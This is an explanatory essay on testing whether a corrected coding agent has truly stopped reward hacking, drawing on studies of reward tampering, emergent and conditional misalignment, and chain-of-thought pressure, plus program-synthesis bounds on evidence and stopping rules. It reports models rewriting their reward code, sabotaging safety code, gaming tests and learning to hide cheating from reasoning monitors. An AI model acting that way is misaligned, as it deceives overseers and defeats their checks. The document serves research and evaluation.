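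An older experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), came closer to that design. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. A few models then rewrote the code that computed their own reward, which no earlier task had taught them to do. Retraining the models not to game the early tasks made this tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The correction therefore reduced a kind of hack it did not cover, but the models had not learned the rule.

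Hacking can spread in a similar way. After Beigi and colleagues trained a model to game coding tasks, its rate of sycophancy, here giving up a correct answer when a user disagreed, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Their detector trained on sycophancy also reduced other hacks. It cut the length of padded responses from 347 to 178 tokens, but it lowered the rate of code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while a detector trained on code lowered it to 19.6%.

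Those last figures show that the detector generalized, not that the agent learned the rule, because the detector remained active while the agent trained on the new tasks. A test of the agent has to leave the detector out of the reward on those tasks, as Khalifa and colleagues did.

### When correction stays in the training context

The effect of a correction can also depend on the setting where it was made. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that learned to hack real coding environments. The models then misbehaved in other ways, including cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research.

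The researchers next applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. The models then behaved well on similar prompts in testing but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools instead of only replying. A developer who relied on the chat tests would have concluded that the correction had worked. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that helped, which suggests that the narrow range of prompts was part of the problem.

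In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied how standard tests can miss such a failure. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to cause harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The rate of harmful answers to ordinary questions fell to about 0.1%. But when a system prompt asked the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the code in the first round of training, the rate was 0.41%. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers under the same prompt.

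A rate of 0.41% is small, and most of it came from two of the eight questions. The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the insecure code with good conversations from the start instead of adding the conversations afterwards. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 22.3% of questions under the coding prompt and to less than 0.4% without it. These experiments show that a network can learn both good and bad behaviour and switch between them on a minor cue. None of them involved rewards or penalties, so they don't show how often a penalty for hacking leaves a similar gap.

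A cue can trigger misbehavior even when it makes no sense as a reason for it. In another experiment, the training data paired answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler. When the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, some claimed to be Hitler at substantial rates. That instruction meant the opposite of the one in training but shared many of its words.

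The models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with inoculation prompting hacked nearly every time their prompts permitted it, but seldom otherwise. They can still hack, and the results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a prompt other than the original permission might also trigger the behavior.

The matched pair is the useful part of their method for a developer. One pair consisted of the question "How do I make a quick buck?" with and without a reference to the maritime industry, posed after training in which only the fish recipes were poisonous. The two questions were otherwise the same, so the difference in harmful answers could be attributed to that reference. To test a corrected coding agent this way, the developer would add features of the original hacked episodes, such as their file layout or prompt format, to tasks on which the agent now behaves well.

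### When a penalty changes only what the agent reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often reveals an intention to cheat. If training also scores this text, the model may learn to leave the intention out while still cheating.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. During one training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

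If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. This is only a rough illustration, since the 26% refers to signs of hacking, not confirmed cases. Still, a developer who tracked hacking by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused these mentions to disappear in the other run, although this doesn't explain why signs of hacking increased. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

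OpenAI studied this kind of pressure in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* describes adding a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the reward. This produced more capable and better-behaved agents when optimization was light, but Khalifa and colleagues recount that under stronger optimization the model learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning while still hacking at high rates.

These agents learned a general way to avoid the monitor instead of learning how to do the task. Renaming files or using new tasks might not reveal this if the developer counted hacks with the same monitor. The test needs a check that does not depend on the text that the penalty shaped, such as hidden tests or a record of which files the agent changed.

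A model's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to how its behaviour will generalize, so asking the agent about its values is no substitute for testing it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on synthetic documents until it said that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model kept to this view under hostile questioning and in debate. According to the paper's subtitle, however, the training did not prevent wider misalignment when the model learned to hack.

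### What distinguishes these cases

The results may differ because training favours whatever change most easily avoids the penalty. In the arithmetic environment, hacking required changing a file, which a simple file comparison caught, so the model could avoid the penalty only by giving up the hack. In Google's run, the model could apparently avoid some of the penalty by leaving certain words out of its reasoning. Helff and colleagues' initial grader gave full reward to a list of names, so once the model had found the list, it could get full reward without a rule.

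The range of training settings probably matters too. Safety training on conversations did little to change how MacDiarmid and colleagues' models behaved when using tools. Timing may also matter. Khalifa and colleagues penalized hacking before it became common, and preventing a habit should be easier than removing it everywhere.

This explanation goes beyond what the experiments prove. They differed in model, task and kind of bad behaviour, and only the paired runs on the train puzzles isolate a single cause. For a new agent, the developer has to measure the result directly.

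### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these methods. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Save three versions of the agent: one from before it learned to hack, one that hacks, and the corrected one. All three are necessary to calculate transfer.

2. List the patches that the agent could have learned, before looking at any results. For each, choose a change to the task that would make the patch fail. Keep these changes out of training, along with at least one whole kind of hack and one kind of setting.

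3. Check every changed task. A reference solution must pass it, and the version that hacks must still hack it fairly often. The version from before the hacking began should solve it about as often as the original task, because agents hack more when honest work is unlikely to succeed.

4. Run the versions on matched pairs of original and changed tasks, with many attempts at each. If the corrected agent hacks 2 of 100 original tasks and 15 of 100 changed ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. A difference between 2 and 5 could easily be luck.

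5. Count hacks with a check that had no part in the reward and doesn't rely on the agent's reasoning. Count them separately with the monitor from training, since a disagreement between the two is evidence that the agent has learned to evade the monitor.

6. Vary what the prompt implies about supervision. The post *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability, and on whether it could earn partial credit. If a new task happens to look less closely supervised than the old one, the developer could mistake a reaction to supervision for a patch that depends on filenames.

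7. Count honest successes, honest failures and refusals separately, as in a regression check.

The written reasoning is easier to interpret if the penalty has never acted on it. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded only outcomes for this reason, with separate environments for training and testing. An earlier fine-tuning stage had still put some pressure on the reasoning.

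The table shows the hacking rate that each hypothesis predicts for the corrected agent. "High" means close to the uncorrected agent's rate, and "unclear" means the hypothesis makes no definite prediction. The rates come from the independent check in every results column except the first.

| What the agent learned | Stored cases, monitor from training | Stored cases, independent check | Details changed | New kind of hack | New setting |
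|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| To evade the monitor | Low | High | High | High | High |
| To avoid certain names or wordings | Low | Low | High | High | Unclear |
| To avoid one technique | Low | Low | Low | High | Unclear |
| To behave well in settings like those in training | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |

Every hypothesis predicts the same result in the first column, which is often the only one a developer measures. Real agents will also produce intermediate rates, because a correction can carry over in part, as it did on HumanEval. In those cases, the transfer formula is more informative than a label of "rule" or "patch". The developer should calculate it separately for each kind of change, since a good average can hide one change that brings the hacking back.

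Suppose the uncorrected coding agent hacks in 60% of attempts in every test, and an earlier version, from before it learned to hack, never does. The corrected agent hacks in 2% of the stored cases and 3% of the same cases with the files renamed, but in 45% of cases where it can skip tests by editing a settings file. Transfer is therefore 95% to the renamed cases but only 25% to the settings-file cases, so the agent has mostly learned to avoid one technique. The developer can train against the settings-file episodes, but will then need a different kind of hack for the next test.

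## Judging how far a finite set of counterexamples generalizes, and when to stop

A test for patches rules out one wrong lesson at a time, and an agent could have learned many others. The developer eventually has to decide whether the counterexamples found so far are enough. In program synthesis, whether they are enough depends on how many wrong programs still fit them. The same counterexamples may rule out every wrong program in one candidate class and leave an enormous number in another.

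### Counting the wrong programs that still fit

In the three-bit example, the counterexamples 100 and 111 were both labeled "accept", and "first bit" was the only one of the six single-bit programs that fit them. If the learner can instead output any function of three bits, there are 2^8 = 256 candidates, because a function can accept or reject each of the eight inputs. The two counterexamples fix two of the answers and leave six open, so 2^6 = 64 functions fit them, and only one of those is the intended rule.

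A class of intermediate size contains the programs that require particular values for some bits and ignore the rest, such as "the first bit is 1 and the third is 0". It has 27 members, since a program can require a 1, require a 0 or ignore the bit at each of the three positions. A program that accepts both 100 and 111 must ignore the second and third bits, because the two inputs differ there, so only "first bit" and "accept everything" remain.

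Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, turn this count into a measure. For a specification S and a set of examples Z, the *potential for overfitting* is

Ω(S, Z) = the number of programs in the class that are correct on every example in Z but violate S

| Candidate class | Ω with no counterexamples | Ω after 100 | Ω after 100 and 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six single-bit programs | 5 | 2 | 0 |
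| 27 programs that require or ignore each bit | 26 | 7 | 1 |
| All 256 functions | 255 | 127 | 63 |

If the class contains a correct program and Ω is zero, a consistent learner must be right, even without an oracle to confirm it. If Ω is above zero, the learner may choose a wrong program, and its examples can't reveal the mistake.

A developer can't count the policies a network could represent, but a huge number surely fit any set of stored episodes. A large network can memorize special cases, so it could behave well in all the stored episodes and do almost anything elsewhere.

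### What a richer class costs

Padhi and colleagues measured how larger classes of candidate programs affect synthesis tools that take a specification and a grammar defining the programs they may output. The researchers ran five CEGIS tools on 180 problems with six grammars, ranging from simple equalities to general integer arithmetic. Each problem required finding *loop invariants*, statements that remain true each time a loop repeats and that help prove a program correct.

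A richer grammar let the tools solve some new problems, but every tool also failed on problems it had solved with a smaller grammar. For example, with multiplication by a constant added to the grammar, CVC4 ran out of time on 21 problems it had solved without it.

Part of the reason is that a larger class takes longer to search. To separate this from overfitting, the researchers counted how many rounds one tool, LoopInvGen, needed on the same problem with different grammars. In 67% of the cases where the richer grammar was slower, the number of rounds stayed the same, which points to a longer search. In 27% of them, it rose, which suggests that the tool was proposing more wrong candidates that fitted its examples.

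One benchmark, fib_19, needed 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with a grammar that could compare variables but not add them. It needed 57 rounds when the grammar also had addition and multiplication by constants, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the richest grammar. The last two runs ended with the same invariant. The extra 31 rounds eliminated candidates such as one that included the condition 2y = n, which happened to fit the examples but had nothing to do with the solution.

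Padhi and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose that there are |X| possible inputs and |Y| possible outputs, and that the candidate class contains more functions than

T(m) = Σ |X|! × |Y|^i / (|X| − i)!, summed from i = 0 to m

Then for every deterministic CEGIS learner there is a solvable problem that it can't solve with m counterexamples, however helpfully the oracle chooses them.

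The proof is a counting argument. T(m) is the number of different sequences of up to m labelled inputs, with no input repeated. For three-bit inputs, yes-or-no outputs and two counterexamples, it equals 1 + 16 + 224 = 241. A deterministic learner makes one proposal after each sequence, so it can propose at most 241 of the 256 possible functions. If the intended rule is one of the 15 or more it never proposes, two counterexamples are not enough.

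In this example the learner does worse than the theorem guarantees. When outputs are yes or no, a counterexample's label must be the opposite of the current proposal's output, so there are only 1 + 8 + 56 = 65 possible sequences. There are therefore at least 191 functions the learner cannot produce.

The theorem also shows that for each problem that defeats one learner, another learner solves it by proposing the correct program first. No learner can do this for every problem in a large class, so success with few counterexamples depends on whether the learner's preferences suit the problem.

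### How many examples it takes to single out a rule

The *teaching dimension* of a class is the number of examples that a helpful teacher needs in order to single out a target, taking the target that needs the most. In symbols,

TD(C) = max over targets c in C of the size of the smallest set of labelled examples that only c fits

The six single-bit programs have a teaching dimension of 2, because one example always leaves three of them and a well-chosen pair leaves only the target. The class of all 256 functions has a teaching dimension of 8, because any input without a label leaves two functions that differ only on that input. The intermediate class has a teaching dimension of 4. For example, to teach "the first two bits are 1", the teacher needs 110 and 111 to show that the third bit doesn't matter, and 011 and 101 to show that the first and second bits do.

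Jha and Seshia prove that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of examples a synthesizer needs to identify every target in a finite class. The bound applies to identification from examples alone, so a single run can end sooner if an exact oracle confirms a lucky guess. For example, a learner that proposed "first bit" at the start would need no counterexamples. Developers of agents have no exact oracle, so the bound is a better guide to the evidence they would need.

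The teaching dimension can be as high as one less than the number of candidates. It is that high for the earlier class, in which one program rejects everything and each of the others accepts a single input, because the teacher has to go through every input to show that the target rejects everything.

Real oracles don't choose the most informative counterexamples, and Jha and Seshia show that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard. Choosing counterexamples at random can be a good substitute. In *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, Angluin and Dohrn (2017) give an algorithm that identifies any target among n candidates in at most log₂ n expected proposals, if the oracle picks counterexamples at random from a known distribution. With 1,024 candidates, the expected number is at most 10, whereas an oracle that picks the least informative counterexamples can force about a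 thousand proposals in some classes. The algorithm has to choose its proposals carefully, which a training update does not do.

### What a preference for simple rules can supply

A learner that can output all 256 functions may still find "first bit" quickly if it tries short formulas first. Suppose it starts with "accept everything" and the oracle returns 000, which the rule rejects. The learner then tries "reject everything", and the oracle returns 100. "First bit" is the only single-bit program that rejects 000 and accepts 100, so the learner proposes it next and finds the rule after two counterexamples.

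The preference for simple formulas had the same effect here as a small candidate class, but only because the intended rule has a short formula. If the rule were "accept inputs with an odd number of 1s", the learner would try many simpler wrong formulas first. Simplicity can also mislead the learner when there are few examples. The simplest function that fits the original pair, 100 and 111, is "accept everything".

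Padhi and colleagues built a preference of this kind into LoopInvGen, which then tried small programs from restricted grammars before larger ones from richer grammars. On problems from a 2018 competition, the new version solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the version that won had solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

Training a neural network evidently favours some of the functions that fit the data over others, even though it doesn't go through a list of formulas. Without such a preference, success on the training tasks would be no reason to expect success on new ones. A preference of this kind is presumably why penalties on arithmetic puzzles also reduced hard-coding on HumanEval.

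This preference for simple rules cannot guarantee that the network learns the intended one, because what counts as simple depends on how the network represents its candidate rules. "Don't tamper with whatever checks your work" is short in English, but a network can follow it only if it recognizes checks in all their forms. "Don't touch files with names like test_dates.py" may be easier to learn. Nobody can list a network's candidate rules in order of preference, so a developer can't work out how many counterexamples it would take to eliminate every rule ranked above the intended one.

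Preferences can outweigh even good evidence, as *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, August 2026) shows for language models that write programs. These programs, called *code world models*, predict how a system will respond to actions so that a planner can choose among them. Aguilar Martín described a simulated system to a language model but left out one rule, then supplied sampled runs of the system. The model wrote a program and revised it until the program reproduced every sampled step or the attempts ran out.

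When the missing rule was a single threshold, such as a wall at a certain position, two versions of GPT-5.4 recovered it exactly in 105 of the 111 attempts whose samples showed it. When the rule covered a two-dimensional region, such as a disc where a moving object gets stuck, they recovered it in none of 156 attempts. Most often they wrote a straight boundary instead.

Neither the candidate class nor the evidence explains this failure. The models wrote the disc rule correctly whenever the description included it. In one version of the experiment, an ordinary least-squares fit recovered the circle from all 20 samples, while GPT-5.4 recovered it from none. GPT-5.4 worked out the radius in all 20 attempts when given the shape and location, but it never found the location and radius when given only the shape.

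The least-squares fit had an advantage because it was restricted to circles. In 18 of the 20 samples, every circle that fitted the data was close to the true one. But in all 20, the smallest convex shape around the observed points of contact also fitted the data, so a learner could identify the disc only if it was restricted to circles in advance.

These models learned from examples in a prompt, not from training updates, so their preferences may differ from those of a network in training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more counterexamples will eventually lead a learner to the intended rule.

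### How many random tests to run

A developer who can't rule out every wrong policy may settle for one that seldom fails. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, shows how a learner can replace an exact oracle with random tests. The test inputs must come independently from a fixed distribution, and each needs a correct label. If the current program fails a test, that input becomes the next counterexample. If it passes them all, the loop stops. The number of tests in round i is

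q_i = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2), rounded up

Here ε is the highest acceptable failure rate, and δ is the acceptable risk of ending with a program that exceeds it.

A program that fails on at least a share ε of inputs passes q_i independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q_i. This is no more than e^(−ε × q_i), which the formula keeps at or below δ/2^i. Over all rounds, the risks add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

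With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the learner needs 369 tests in the first round, 439 in the second and 993 in the tenth. Ten rounds take at most 6,813 tests. The number per round grows because each round gives another bad program a chance to pass by luck. A program that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If ten such programs are each run on 300 new tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

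The loop may also never reach a program that passes. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) uses random tests to learn finite automata, and limits the number of rounds because the target may be something no finite automaton can represent. A developer who doesn't know whether training can produce a hack-free agent needs a similar limit.

The calculation is simpler with only one version to test. If an agent hacks in a share p of tasks, the probability that it completes n independent tasks without hacking is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. So after 300 clean tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the hacking rate is below 1%.

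Requiring zero hacks can reject an agent that rarely hacks. An agent with a true hacking rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of hacking at least once in 300 tests. The developer can decide in advance to tolerate one hack, in which case the 95% bound becomes about 4.7/n, and a limit of 1% requires about 475 tests. Deciding this after seeing the hack would invalidate the calculation.

The bound applies only to hacks that the check can recognize. If the check misses a fifth of hacks at random, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%, but if it always misses one kind, the tests provide no evidence about that kind. The tests also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks provide much less evidence than 300 different tasks if the agent tends to hack the same tasks every time.

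An average over all tasks can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose the agent can edit the test files in 2% of tasks. A random sample of 300 will contain about six of these, and six clean results show only that the hacking rate within the group is below about 39%. To bound that rate at 1%, the developer has to draw 300 tasks from the group.

### Why the bounds don't cover searches or later versions

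An attacker looks for the tasks on which the agent is most likely to fail, so its attempts are not a random sample of ordinary use. The developer therefore can't conclude from 300 failed attacks that the agent hacks in fewer than 1% of tasks. The result is more reassuring than 300 random tests if the attacks were harder than ordinary tasks, but less reassuring if they were all versions of the same unsuccessful idea.

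Aguilar Martín gives an exact formula for tests that someone chooses in light of earlier results. The probability that n such tests all miss a fault is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_n)

where r_i is the chance that test i reveals the fault, given that the earlier tests did not. With independent random tests, every r_i has the same value, and a long clean run is evidence that this value is small. With chosen tests, the r_i can all be near zero because the search is looking in the wrong place, and the developer has no way to tell.

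Stored counterexamples can't serve as random tests either, because the agent has trained on them. Angluin's learner also learns from the tests it fails, but its guarantee holds because it draws new random tests for each new program.

Choosing the best of many versions causes a milder form of the same problem. If 20 versions each hack in 1% of tasks and each is tested on 300 tasks, there is about a 63% chance that at least one shows no hacking. The developer should choose a version first, then test it on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

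Agents raise a further difficulty because their actions affect which situations they meet next, whereas a three-bit program receives the same eight inputs whatever it outputs. An update that makes a coding agent run the tests earlier will make it see more failure messages, and it may respond to those by hacking. Replaying situations saved from the old version's episodes would not reveal this.

The random-test bound can therefore apply only to one fixed version of the agent, running whole episodes on fresh tasks. It does not carry over to the next version, and it stops applying to the same version if users start giving it different work.

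### How sampled checks miss rare rules

In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments, a cart moves along a line with a small reward to the left and a much larger one far to the right. A wall blocks the way to the larger reward. The acceptance check compares a program's predictions with 40 runs in which the cart moves at random. A program that leaves out the wall passes if none of the runs reaches the wall.

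| Position of the wall | Random runs that hit it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Planner's runs that hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 91% | 100% |

The last column shows how often a planner hit the wall when it used a program that left the wall out. The program predicted that the cart could reach the larger reward, so the planner drove the cart into the wall in all 20 test runs at every wall position. With the wall at 8, this planner earned 0.02 on average, compared with 17.77 for a planner that knew about the wall.

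Language models made the same mistake when no run in their sample touched the wall. With the wall at 8, this was true of 20 separate samples. Each time, the model wrote a program without the wall, the check accepted it, and the planner got stuck. Better learning could not have solved this problem, because programs with and without the wall make identical predictions on such a sample. Only prior knowledge or a fuller description of the system could have favoured the right program.

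Aguilar Martín describes the procedure as CEGIS with a random-sampling oracle, so a clean result may only mean that the fault is rare. The check would need 262 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one collision with the wall at 8.

Most of the experiments checked each program against the same runs the model had used to write it. Aguilar Martín later tested the saved programs on fresh runs, and of the 650 that had passed perfectly, 40 failed. A second sample helps, but not enough for a rule as rare as the wall at 8, which two samples of 40 would still both miss about 40% of the time.

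A fresh sample can also miss rules that the model made up. In a similar experiment with a pendulum, four programs contained the correct stop and a false one on the opposite side, where none of their sampled runs had gone. Three of the four also passed the fresh check. Aguilar Martín found the false stops by comparing the programs with the true system at a grid of points, including some that random runs rarely reached.

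A single well-chosen test can expose a fault that thousands of random ones miss. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, July 2026) describes a small game with hidden information and a deliberately faulty program for inferring that information. The program made no errors in 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, yet a planner that used it lost every game, where an evenly matched player would be expected to win half. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random games with one played by a trusted planner, the check found four errors and rejected the program.

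Both studies used simulated systems that Aguilar Martín designed to show the effect, so we can't infer from them how common it is. But an agent in training probably resembles the planner more than the random runs, because training reinforces ways to cheat that earn high reward, even if they are rare in a random sample of tasks. The developer should test in situations where a capable agent would look for an advantage, as well as on typical tasks.

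### A stopping checklist

Before the loop starts, the developer should decide what hacking rate is acceptable and how many rounds to allow. Passing scores from the grader don't count toward the decision. The checks below should all use the same fixed version of the agent.

1. Rerun the stored counterexamples, with several attempts at each. If the agent no longer hacks them, the correction has held on those cases. Since the agent trained on them, this is very little evidence about others.

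2. Run the changed tasks and the kinds of hack held back from training. If the agent behaves well on these, it probably didn't learn a patch that depends on those particular differences. Other patches remain possible.

3. Have a strong attacker search for hacks with a fixed budget, beginning with the most harmful kinds. If it finds none, that method with that budget has failed against this version. The developer can't turn this into a hacking rate, and another method may still succeed.

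4. Draw n fresh tasks at random from the work that the agent will do, and use a check that had no part in the reward. If there are no hacks, the rate of detectable hacking on such work is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If earlier versions have already failed this test, use the larger sample that Angluin's formula gives for the current round.

5. Draw a separate sample from each small group of tasks where hacking would be easy or especially harmful. A clean result supports a bound for that group alone.

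6. Where part of the task has a complete formal specification, run a complete verifier on the agent's output. If it finds no counterexample, that output meets that part of the specification on every input. This does not extend to the agent's next output.

7. If any check finds a new hack, return to training, and replace the tests that the agent has now trained on. If the rounds run out first, record the loop as unfinished. Running out of rounds is no reason to accept the latest version.

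8. After release, keep testing random samples of the agent's real work. Repeat the whole checklist when the agent is updated or its work changes, because the earlier clean results no longer apply.
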